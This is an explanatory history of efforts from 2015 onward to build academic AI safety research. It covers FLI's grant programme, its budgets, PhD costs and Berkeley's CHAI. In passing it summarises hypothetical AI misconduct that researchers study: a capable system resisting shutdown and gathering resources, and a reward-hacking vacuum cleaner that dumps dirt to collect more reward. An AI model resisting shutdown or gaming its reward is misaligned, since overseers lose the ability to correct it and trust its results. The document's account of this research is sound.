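# Early efforts to build academic AI safety research after 2015, and why they stayed small

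## What was AI safety research in 2015, and what does a new university field need?

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is the part concerned with making a system pursue what people intend. Until 2015, computer science departments did very little of this work. That year a group of philanthropists and well-known professors set out to make it a normal university subject, first through a research grant programme and then through new academic centres. A decade later, universities publish many papers on AI safety, but the best-known work and the largest teams are at companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

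### The field before 2015

The organised part of the field began outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no academic post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The news site Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work, and many prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them in. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute first aimed to create a friendly AI itself, and the organisations of those years had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology.

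The main academic center for AI safety was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the fullest version of the argument behind the field's concerns. A very capable system would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off whatever its goal was, including a badly chosen one such as making as many paperclips as possible. A few individuals had worked on parts of the problem. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2007 that self-improving systems naturally develop such subgoals, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville had studied how to confine a dangerous system.

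The field was tiny in 2015. Open Philanthropy, which would soon become its largest funder, was still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell when it surveyed the field that summer. The survey, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), put MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1.24 million and FHI's annual budget, which also covered work on other threats to humanity, at about $1 million. It also found that very little of the attention to the problem came from people with real expertise in machine learning.

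Mainstream AI researchers had given the subject some attention. In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), their main scholarly society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures under Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell. The panellists doubted that AI would improve itself in a runaway cycle, or "intelligence explosion", but they favoured more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Little followed. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

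### The conference, the letter and the gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston under the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, brought the two groups together. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with funding from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a mainstream organising committee that included Horvitz, Selman, the three founders of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers barred journalists and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission. Much of the programme dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One afternoon covered the intelligence explosion, with Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk as speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel.

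The meeting produced an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped to organise the conference. The total later passed 11,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists the signatories who mattered for the field's standing: Russell; Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI; Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon; Leslie Kaelbling of MIT; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning.

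The letter they signed was mild. The signatories said that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and they recommended more work on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", so that these systems do what people want. They did not ask for a law, a pause or a particular sum of money, and the letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

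The detail was in an attached document, later published as an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It covers much more than AI safety as defined above, including unemployment, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. It divides the work for computer scientists into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not still behave badly. Security covers attacks by outsiders, and control covers people's ability to correct a system once it is running.

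Alignment addresses the gap between verification and validity. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the system still harmful, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump and clean up the same dirt for ever. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

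For the long term, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" applied the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. It discussed the difficulty of "aligning" the values of powerful systems with human ones, and proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do, as one approach. It also suggested work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or changes to their goals. It argued that some spending on this research was justified because few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of such systems was negligible, and households buy fire insurance without thinking a fire likely.

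The document's breadth helped it gather signatures but also makes them hard to interpret. A professor could sign out of interest in verified software or fair labour markets and have no view on the risk of losing control of AI. GiveWell said it was unsure how far the signatories saw themselves as supporting research on that risk, and added that if they did not, signing without comment suggested they had not engaged with the question. The letter is good evidence that established researchers no longer minded being associated with the subject, but weak evidence that they meant to work on it.

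On 15 January 2015, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for a worldwide research programme, most of it for technical work. In a statement quoted by Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, he pointed to the views of researchers in the field: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI would award the money to professors and others through an open competition.

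### How a university field pays its way

Professors at research universities choose their own topics and raise most of the money for them. The university does not usually pick a subject and then hire people to work on it. If a professor's proposal to a funder succeeds, the grant pays for research assistants, most of whom are PhD students, and perhaps for a postdoc, a researcher with a doctorate on a contract of a few years. These people do much of the daily work. The University of Texas at Austin, for example, tells applicants to its large computer science department that most PhD students have support for their first five years from some mixture of fellowships, research posts and teaching posts.

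The process is slow. The median American doctorate took 5.7 years in 2023, across all subjects (Nam, 2025, *How Much Does a Ph.D. Cost?*). At that pace, a student who read the open letter, applied the following winter and started in autumn 2016 would have finished in 2022, and could not have competed for a junior professorship until then. Junior professors typically work for about another six years before the university decides whether to give them tenure, meaning a permanent post.

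That decision rests largely on publications and on letters from senior researchers in the same area. In computer science, the papers that count most appear at a few selective conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML in machine learning, where other researchers review each submission. Besides money, a new subject therefore needs reviewers who can recognise a good paper on it and senior professors who can vouch for young researchers. Without them, even a bright student who chooses the subject takes a career risk that students in an established field such as computer vision do not face.

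Over the long run, government usually funds university research. In American computer science, the money comes mainly from the National Science Foundation and the defence agencies. A private donor can start something quickly, but a professor who hires students for five or six years wants funding that will last that long. Public money is also limited. Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026) reports that the federal research budget for higher education grew only 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2020, and the university found that grants to individual investigators had not kept up with inflation.

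Grants also carry overhead, which a university charges as a percentage on top of direct costs to cover buildings, administration and other general costs. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* set it at 62% for most federal grants from July 2026. Private funders often refuse to pay so much, and FLI capped it at 15%. Universities can recover some of the difference by charging these grants more for tuition. At Stanford, from autumn 2026, a grant with full overhead pays 25% of a research assistant's tuition and the university pays the rest, whereas a grant with a lower rate pays 60%. Stanford says its latest 20-point rise in the subsidy saves a professor about $8,500 per student a year, which implies that a donor who declines full overhead pays roughly $15,000 more in tuition per student a year.

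### What one PhD student costs

At MIT, which is at the expensive end, a doctoral research assistant costs a professor's grant roughly $113,000 a year. MIT pays doctoral students on fellowships $52,764 in 2026–27, and research assistants received the same rate as fellows the year before. Tuition was about $62,000 in 2024–25. The grant pays 45% of that, or some $27,900, under the rules in MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). Overhead at 62% adds about $32,700. It is charged on the stipend but not on tuition, which universities exclude, as Wake Forest University's *ORSP Process for Budgeting for a Graduate Student* explains. The total would be slightly higher at current tuition.

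The sum is smaller when overhead is low. MIT adds a fee of only 10% for students working on off-campus projects, and its budget sheet for them comes to about $88,000 for 2024–25. Some universities are also cheaper. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) tells engineering professors to budget $50,588 for a PhD student and $71,233 for a postdoc, apparently before overhead.

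A PhD student at the sort of department whose professors signed the letter now costs roughly $100,000 a year, not counting computers, travel or any of the professor's salary. At that price a whole doctorate costs about $570,000, so Musk's $10 million would pay for 17 or 18 of them. Stanford found that the cost of a research assistant rose about 45% between 2016 and 2026. If costs rose as much elsewhere, the gift would have paid for about 25 doctorates at the prices of the time. This was a large sum for a field with funding of a couple of million dollars a year, but it was only about enough to staff two or three good-sized university labs for the length of one PhD.

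### What the founders expected

The people involved hoped the $10 million would serve as field-building, meaning spending that leaves behind a lasting body of researchers. None of them thought it would solve the technical problems. Open Philanthropy added its own money to FLI's competition, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains that decision, called the competition the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject. Open Philanthropy's staff cared about the projects' results, but they also wanted good academics to find applying worth their time, and they didn't want rejection to put talented people off the subject for good.

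A year later, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out the larger plan in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted leading researchers in AI and machine learning to play leading roles in thinking about the risks, but observed that their fields gave them little cultural or institutional incentive to do so. Open Philanthropy would look for academic centres, workshops and individual researchers to fund, along with fellowships to bring young people into the field. He thought philanthropy worked best when it steadily supported a growing field over many years. He noted that government funders were interested but seemed to work under heavy constraints.

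The reasoning behind this was sensible given how universities work. Respected professors would make the subject respectable, their students would become the next professors, and conferences would come to accept the papers routinely. In time, safety would become an ordinary part of computer science, with ordinary public funding. The letter had already described its programme as an expansion of the field of AI, a larger ambition than creating a new specialism beside it.

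The funders also had doubts. GiveWell warned in 2015 that other people might do the most important work later, once the risks were closer and easier to understand, and that this could make early efforts redundant. One of Karnofsky's reservations was that well-funded AI companies might end up pursuing essentially every relevant line of research themselves. By the time Karnofsky wrote this, Musk had turned his attention and a good deal of his money to the newly founded OpenAI.

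## What did the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants pay for?

Within a week of Musk's pledge, FLI opened a competition for the money. It published its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, with first outlines due by 1 March, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). Applicants who passed that stage had until 17 May to submit a full proposal, and the winners could start work on 1 September, which was unusually fast for university research. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, later thought that a slower schedule and more advice from AI researchers would have spared applicants some confusion.

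### The terms

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered two kinds of grant, described in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). A project grant of about $100,000 to $500,000 would support a small group for up to three years, and a centre grant of about $500,000 to $1.5 million would establish a new research centre. FLI invited centre proposals only on AI policy and forecasting, so a computer scientist who wanted to build a lasting technical group could not apply for the larger sums.

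FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. Any project that would make AI more robust or more beneficial was eligible. This category is broader than AI safety research as defined here, and includes topics such as the labour market. Among eligible projects, FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was at the time.

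FLI also told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the defence research agency DARPA or companies. A small donor has good reason to fund work that nobody else will. But the founders were counting on public money to sustain the field later, and FLI was choosing the projects that public agencies were least likely to take over.

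The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) set no minimum qualifications, and applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject. The grants could pay students, postdocs and other researchers, or buy a professor some time away from teaching, but they could not pay for computing facilities. That exclusion mattered less in 2015 than it would now. For example, support from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research, includes compute.

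In practice, a three-year award had to be renewed each year. FLI planned to review every project annually and warned that it would probably end funding for some and reduce it for others, while a few might get more. It also refused to support what it called "fishing for money", in which a researcher repackages an existing programme to suit a new funder. If FLI funded such a project by mistake, it would not renew the grant.

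### From 300 applications to 37 awards

About 300 teams requested a total of about $100 million, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that March. That averages about $330,000 per team, and FLI had $6 million for the whole round. Its reviewers, mostly professors of AI, law or economics, invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals.

FLI then urged these finalists to ask for less, writing "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget" in an email that GiveWell reproduced. It predicted a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and another significant increase for those costing $100,000. FLI pointed out that its 15% cap on overhead left more of each grant for research. Under that cap, a $250,000 grant leaves about $217,000 for research. At MIT's present federal rate of 62%, a professor could need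 as much as $350,000 to have the same amount left. FLI added that a small success could lead to follow-up grants, which it hoped to offer in the near future.

Open Philanthropy had been reading the proposals to decide whether to add money. Around May it concluded that $6 million would leave several promising ones unfunded, and it eventually contributed $1,186,000. This also made it easier to meet a condition on Musk's donation, which FLI had to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted equal sums each year, so funding a one-year project from the donation would leave the same amount unspent in both the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's money could cover the shorter projects. Its program officer, Howie Lempel, also helped rework the budgets of about ten other projects to fit the three-year schedule.

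Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel. He supported eleven proposals at the first stage, of which ten advanced and four won grants. In its review of the programme after eighteen months, Open Philanthropy judged that the ten would probably have been rejected at the first stage without his support.

Some teams at leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two stages. GiveWell suspected that this was partly because pressure on budgets meant writing a long proposal for a modest sum. It thought this might also help explain why the winners included little deep learning, the method based on many-layered neural networks that was already transforming AI and underlies today's frontier models. GiveWell never asked the teams that withdrew, so this is a guess, but several applicants who stayed had considered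 withdrawing for the same reason. One of the few winning projects to tackle deep learning directly, at Georgia Tech, was on recognising when a deep network is about to make a mistake.

### What the winners worked on

Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced on 1 July that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* describes the task of this joint Oxford–Cambridge policy centre as studying the long-term impacts of AI and developing policies to reduce the risks. More than a fifth of the money went to a policy centre led by a philosopher, where it could do little to train machine learning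 researchers.

Another $449,000 or so went to four conference and education projects, including a summer programme for students and a series of workshops on autonomous machines. The other 32 awards funded research on topics ranging from liability law to the mathematics of self-improving agents.

Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley received $342,727 to extend inverse reinforcement learning, one of the approaches proposed in the open letter's research document. In the usual version, the machine only observes the person. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes the cooperative version that Russell's team proposed, in which the person and the machine are players in a game and may have different actions available to them. The team also wanted to account for human limitations. A system that assumed people always achieve what they care about might conclude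 that they do not much mind cancer, because nobody has cured it. The machine is limited too, because it has to decide when to stop deliberating and act.

Owain Evans, a postdoc at Oxford, used a $227,212 grant to work on the same weakness. People often hold false beliefs or abandon their plans when a more immediate reward appears. A system that assumes all behaviour is optimal will misread them, and might infer that someone who keeps putting off a job does not want it done. *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) describes how Evans and his co-authors built these failings into a model of human choice. In tests, the model accurately recovered the preferences of simulated agents moving around a grid. When the researchers asked several hundred people online what the agents wanted, their answers were similar to the model's. A second paper showed that a system that ignores these failings can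 make arbitrarily bad mistakes.

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000. If a person has to approve everything a system does, the system is safe but slow and expensive to run. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes his alternative, in which the system does what its operator would have chosen if consulted. But the system may mispredict the operator's choice, and some tasks are too complex for the operator to judge without help. The second problem has since become one of the central ones in alignment research.

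Tom Dietterich at Oregon State University and Stefano Ermon at Stanford both worked on reliability. AI researchers had long used probability to handle uncertainty about possibilities they had thought of, and Dietterich wanted systems that could also cope with possibilities they had missed. His algorithms would detect unexpected changes in the world, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one, and ask a person for help. Ermon worked on the probability calculations inside AI systems, such as a self-driving car's estimate of the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, and faster approximate methods usually have no guaranteed limit on their error. Ermon proposed methods that would be fast enough and also produce a certificate of accuracy.

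Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make robots that could explain their actions. Her group's CoBots, which carry objects and guide visitors around a university building, spent much of their time out of sight, and nobody could tell why they had taken a particular route. *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the team wrote software that turned a robot's log into a plain English account, with a level of detail suited to the listener. A developer might want the battery levels, while a visitor might only want to know how long it takes to get from one office to another.

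The last of these projects shows how hard it was to apply the rule against repackaging. Explanation is a reasonable safety topic, and the project led to two conference papers in its first year. But the CoBots had already travelled more than 1,000 kilometres by the time of Kumar's article, and getting them to describe their journeys was a natural next step for a robotics group, whether or not it was interested in AI safety.

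### Less than one student a year

Seven million dollars among 37 teams comes to about $189,000 each, but Bostrom's centre raises that average. The other 36 teams averaged about $153,000, or $51,000 a year if the grants ran for three years. If the university took its full 15% overhead, the researchers had about $44,000 a year to spend. The real figures may be lower, since the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. With that total, the average without the centre was about $46,000 a year before overhead.

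A PhD student at the sort of department whose professors signed the open letter would have cost around $70,000 a year at the time, if costs elsewhere have since risen as fast as Stanford's. The typical grant therefore paid for about three-quarters of one student. Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost, and it planned to find out why. FLI's advice to finalists must be part of the reason. Stretching shorter projects over three years would have lowered the yearly sums further.

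The timing was also wrong for recruiting students. FLI announced the winners in July, after American departments had chosen the students who would start that autumn. A professor who wanted to recruit a new student for the project would have had to wait until autumn 2016, and the multi-year grants ended on 31 August 2018, only two years into a degree that typically takes five to six. The money was better suited to people already in place, such as a postdoc or a student who needed a new topic. Even a modest salary could use up a whole grant. Grace (2015) explains in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and a website.

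Grantees told Open Philanthropy that the one-year instalments made it harder to plan their work and hiring, and to get their universities to approve those plans. Open Philanthropy treated this as a minor lesson, but it looks more serious for a professor who is about to promise a student five or six years of support.

### Papers, workshops and a call from Washington

After eighteen months, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. A little more than one paper per project was a respectable start, given how small the projects were. The workshop count is less informative because it includes workshops that grantees only attended. Open Philanthropy singled out a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, then a student at Stanford, organised in 2016 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. It gave safety researchers a place at a meeting that mainstream researchers already attended.

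Open Philanthropy's staff also sorted most of the awards by their likely value to the field. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without a grant. The staff were less impressed by six policy and strategy projects, at least some of which might have gone ahead anyway. They thought the same of eight awards to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. The staff had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

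The programme may have influenced public funders as well. Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director at the NSF, contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. A few words in such a call could do more to get governments to fund safety research than several $150,000 projects, though the letter deserves at least as much credit here as the grants. Open Philanthropy concluded that professors like Russell had more influence over agencies like the NSF than it had thought. It also suspected that the publicity around FLI's grants was linked to a new DARPA programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

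Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that were nominally relevant to AI safety but in practice continued whatever the researchers would have done anyway. FLI had forbidden this, but the grants' small size probably made it more common, because $50,000 a year is too little to start a new line of research but a useful supplement to an existing one.

### The second round and the fellowships

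FLI had said in 2015 that it would put the remaining $4 million of Musk's money into the areas that proved most promising. The second round came three years later and was much smaller. According to Open Philanthropy, it had given FLI $100,000, mainly to organise a further call for technical proposals. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) says that 181 teams applied for $47 million in total, and that FLI awarded $2 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten winners, all at universities or colleges.

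| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that applied | about 300 | 181 |
| Money they asked for | about $100 million | $47 million |
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
| Money awarded | about $7 million | $2 million |
| Share of applicants who won | 12% | 6% |
| Average grant | $189,000 | $200,000 |

The new round focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems as flexible as people across a wide range of tasks, and left out most of the related subjects FLI had funded in 2015. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 to extend his mathematical theory of intelligent agents to the problem of controlling them. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $250,000 for work on robots that learn what different people prefer by asking them to compare options.

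Only two of the 37 recipients from 2015, Ermon and Evans, won money again. Evans's new project tested Christiano's idea that a person with help from an AI system could oversee a slightly better system, which would then help to oversee the next one, so that the overseer always stays ahead. This can only work if people can break difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent pieces. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes Evans's plan to study whether they can, using people as stand-ins for the AI. In this case FLI supported one line of thought for six years, but its support for nearly everyone else ended on 31 August 2018, the day before the new grants could begin.

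The later careers of the four best-known grantees are a rough guide to the programme's lasting effects, though all four cared about AI safety before FLI funded them. By 2020 Russell was running CHAI, Christiano was leading alignment work at OpenAI, Evans was still studying AI safety at Oxford, and Steinhardt had become a professor at Berkeley with safety among his main interests. All four were still in the field in the mid-2020s. By then Evans led a non-profit group in Berkeley, and Christiano had founded another non-profit and then taken a senior post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Russell remains a professor at Berkeley and director of CHAI, according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*.

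The established researchers whom FLI hoped to attract followed more varied paths. Dietterich kept working on the subject of his grant, systems that recognise unfamiliar situations. Veloso left for JPMorgan Chase in 2018 to lead its AI research. Ermon became best known for helping to develop diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. A handful of careers suggest, though they cannot prove, that the grants did more to support people already committed to AI safety than to convert those who were not.

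FLI later moved from funding projects to funding individual researchers. With money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, it set up PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in "AI existential safety", and the first fellows began in 2022. According to the grants directory Granted AI, the round that closed in November 2025 offered PhD students tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 towards research costs such as travel and computing. Over five years, the stipend alone comes to $200,000, more than the average project outside the Oxford–Cambridge centre received in 2015. Students with a fellowship can also approach professors who have no grant for safety research, which removes one of the main obstacles to working on a new subject.

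The Future of Life Institute's other recent grants have less to do with university research. In 2025, it gave general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and paid for a fellowship that prepares people for careers in European AI policy.

### Could small grants have founded lasting groups?

Grants on these terms were very unlikely to establish a research group. A group needs several students at different stages, so that the older ones can teach the newer ones, and funding that lasts longer than any one student's stay. FLI's typical grant was too small to support one student for half a doctorate. At 2015 prices, the $5.5 million that went to the 36 smaller awards could instead have paid for about 14 complete doctorates, enough for three or four professors to each build a group.

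In FLI's defense, it was not trying to found groups. In 2015 GiveWell thought it too early to be confident about which lines of research would prove relevant, and FLI had little way of knowing which professors would take to the subject. Three or four large grants would have been a bet on the few people already known to be interested. Spreading the money let dozens of teams try the subject at little cost, and gave many of them a reason to think seriously about safety for the first time. FLI had told newcomers that they needed no record in the area, and its criteria for choosing projects included the effect on a researcher's career.

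Small grants also supported more junior researchers. Evans's team spent part of its time writing an online textbook on how machines can infer preferences, aimed at readers who knew mathematics and programming but not AI, because similar material had drawn people into the field before. Daniel Filan, Evans's research assistant, contributed to the textbook and went on to do a doctorate at CHAI. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, also collaborated with Evans.

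This is a good defence of the first round, but seed money works when the funder follows it with larger and longer grants for the projects that do well. FLI had encouraged its finalists to expect such grants, but its next round came three years later, totalled less than a third of the original sum, and supported two of the original 37 recipients. Researchers who wanted to continue had to look elsewhere, and FLI had chosen their projects partly because the usual funders would not want them. Russell had less trouble than most. In 2016, a year into his FLI grant, he secured several million dollars from Open Philanthropy and other donors for his own centre.

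## What did Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI set out to do, and what did it become?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at UC Berkeley in August 2016, with Stuart Russell as director and $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy for its first five years. The grant was about four-fifths of what FLI had divided among 37 teams the year before. CHAI's goal, according to its *About* page, is to find the means to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

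### Plans and budgets

Seven other professors took part. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both work on robots, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley. Bart Selman, who had helped lead the AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures, and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan.

Open Philanthropy was studying how donors had built other academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centres. It expected CHAI to give curious researchers a place to learn about AI safety, and to let those already committed spend more of their time on it. It also expected a well-funded centre at a major university to help establish the subject as part of machine learning. Russell was another reason to support CHAI, because Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused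 on the risks that concerned it.

Russell's existing grants were too small or paid out too slowly to start a centre. Besides his FLI grant, he had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, spread over ten years. Most of this money was already committed. He had also applied to the NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those awards was fierce and the decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy set its grant without waiting for it.

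Russell thought CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, if donors funded it fully. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Its staff estimated a 50% chance that two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. Open Philanthropy's grants supplied about $1.3 million a year over that period, so CHAI needed about $700,000 a year from other sources to reach the spending target.

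Open Philanthropy later made further grants. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 for students and postdocs, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a five-year renewal of $11,955,246. With the founding grant, these grants total about $17.7 million, or $1.8 million a year over ten years.

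About $3 million more went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate non-profit that hires people and buys equipment for CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* describes the first of these grants, which paid for contractors and part-time staff. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineers, and paid BERI to hire some. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* lists a further grant for the same purpose. According to Good Ventures, later funding paid for a computing cluster. Open Philanthropy also paid for interns.

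| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers and general help |
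| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 | Interns, over two years |

Open Philanthropy's support therefore came to about $20.7 million, averaging roughly $1.6 million a year before the 2021 renewal and $2.7 million a year over the five years after it. Other donors gave much less. By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows that FLI gave BERI $365,000 in 2024 for its work with CHAI.

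These gifts total about $22 million, or $2.2 million a year, less than a third of the budget Russell had in mind. The total excludes government research grants and money that professors raised for their own labs, but that funding would have had to more than triple the total to match his plan. At roughly $100,000 a year for a PhD student, $2.2 million would support about 22 students if CHAI paid for nothing else.

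CHAI also hired slowly at first. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records that an assistant director arrived in October 2017 and the first research scientist in March 2018, nineteen months after the launch. CHAI's *Our People* lists ten professors, three administrative staff, six researchers and seven research fellows, as well as graduate students. These numbers are only a rough guide because the page is partly out of date and still lists one professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Most of the professors also have their own research programmes (Emma Pierson, for example, studies inequality and healthcare), so the group working mainly on Russell's agenda is smaller than the list.

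The five-year 2021 grant ended around January 2026, and CHAI was still active that summer. It invited about 250 people to a four-day meeting in June on the California coast, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

### Inferring what people want

CHAI's research began with a criticism of how engineers normally build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody has to specify the reward, and people are bad at this. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt can collect more reward by dumping its dirt and picking it up again. Russell calls giving a machine a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI.

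Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour and works out what reward that person seems to be maximising. Andrew Ng and Russell set out this problem in 2000. Many rewards fit the same actions. If every outcome had a reward of zero, for instance, anything a person did would be optimal. Algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the candidates. Some pick the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, and others start with a probability for each possible reward and update it as they process more behaviour.

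*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to align machines. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning will learn that coffee is rewarding and may pursue it for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is and lets the learner try.

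They replaced the silent observer with the two-player game that Russell's team had outlined in its FLI proposal, now usually called an assistance game. It has the following parts:

- a set S of possible states of the world
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function R that depends on the state, both actions and the person's actual preference θ
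- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start of the game, chance selects a state and a preference θ. Only the person sees θ. On every turn, both players observe the state and choose an action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share a reward, the machine does best by learning what the person wants, and the person does best by making that easy to learn. Nobody has to program teaching or learning as separate goals.

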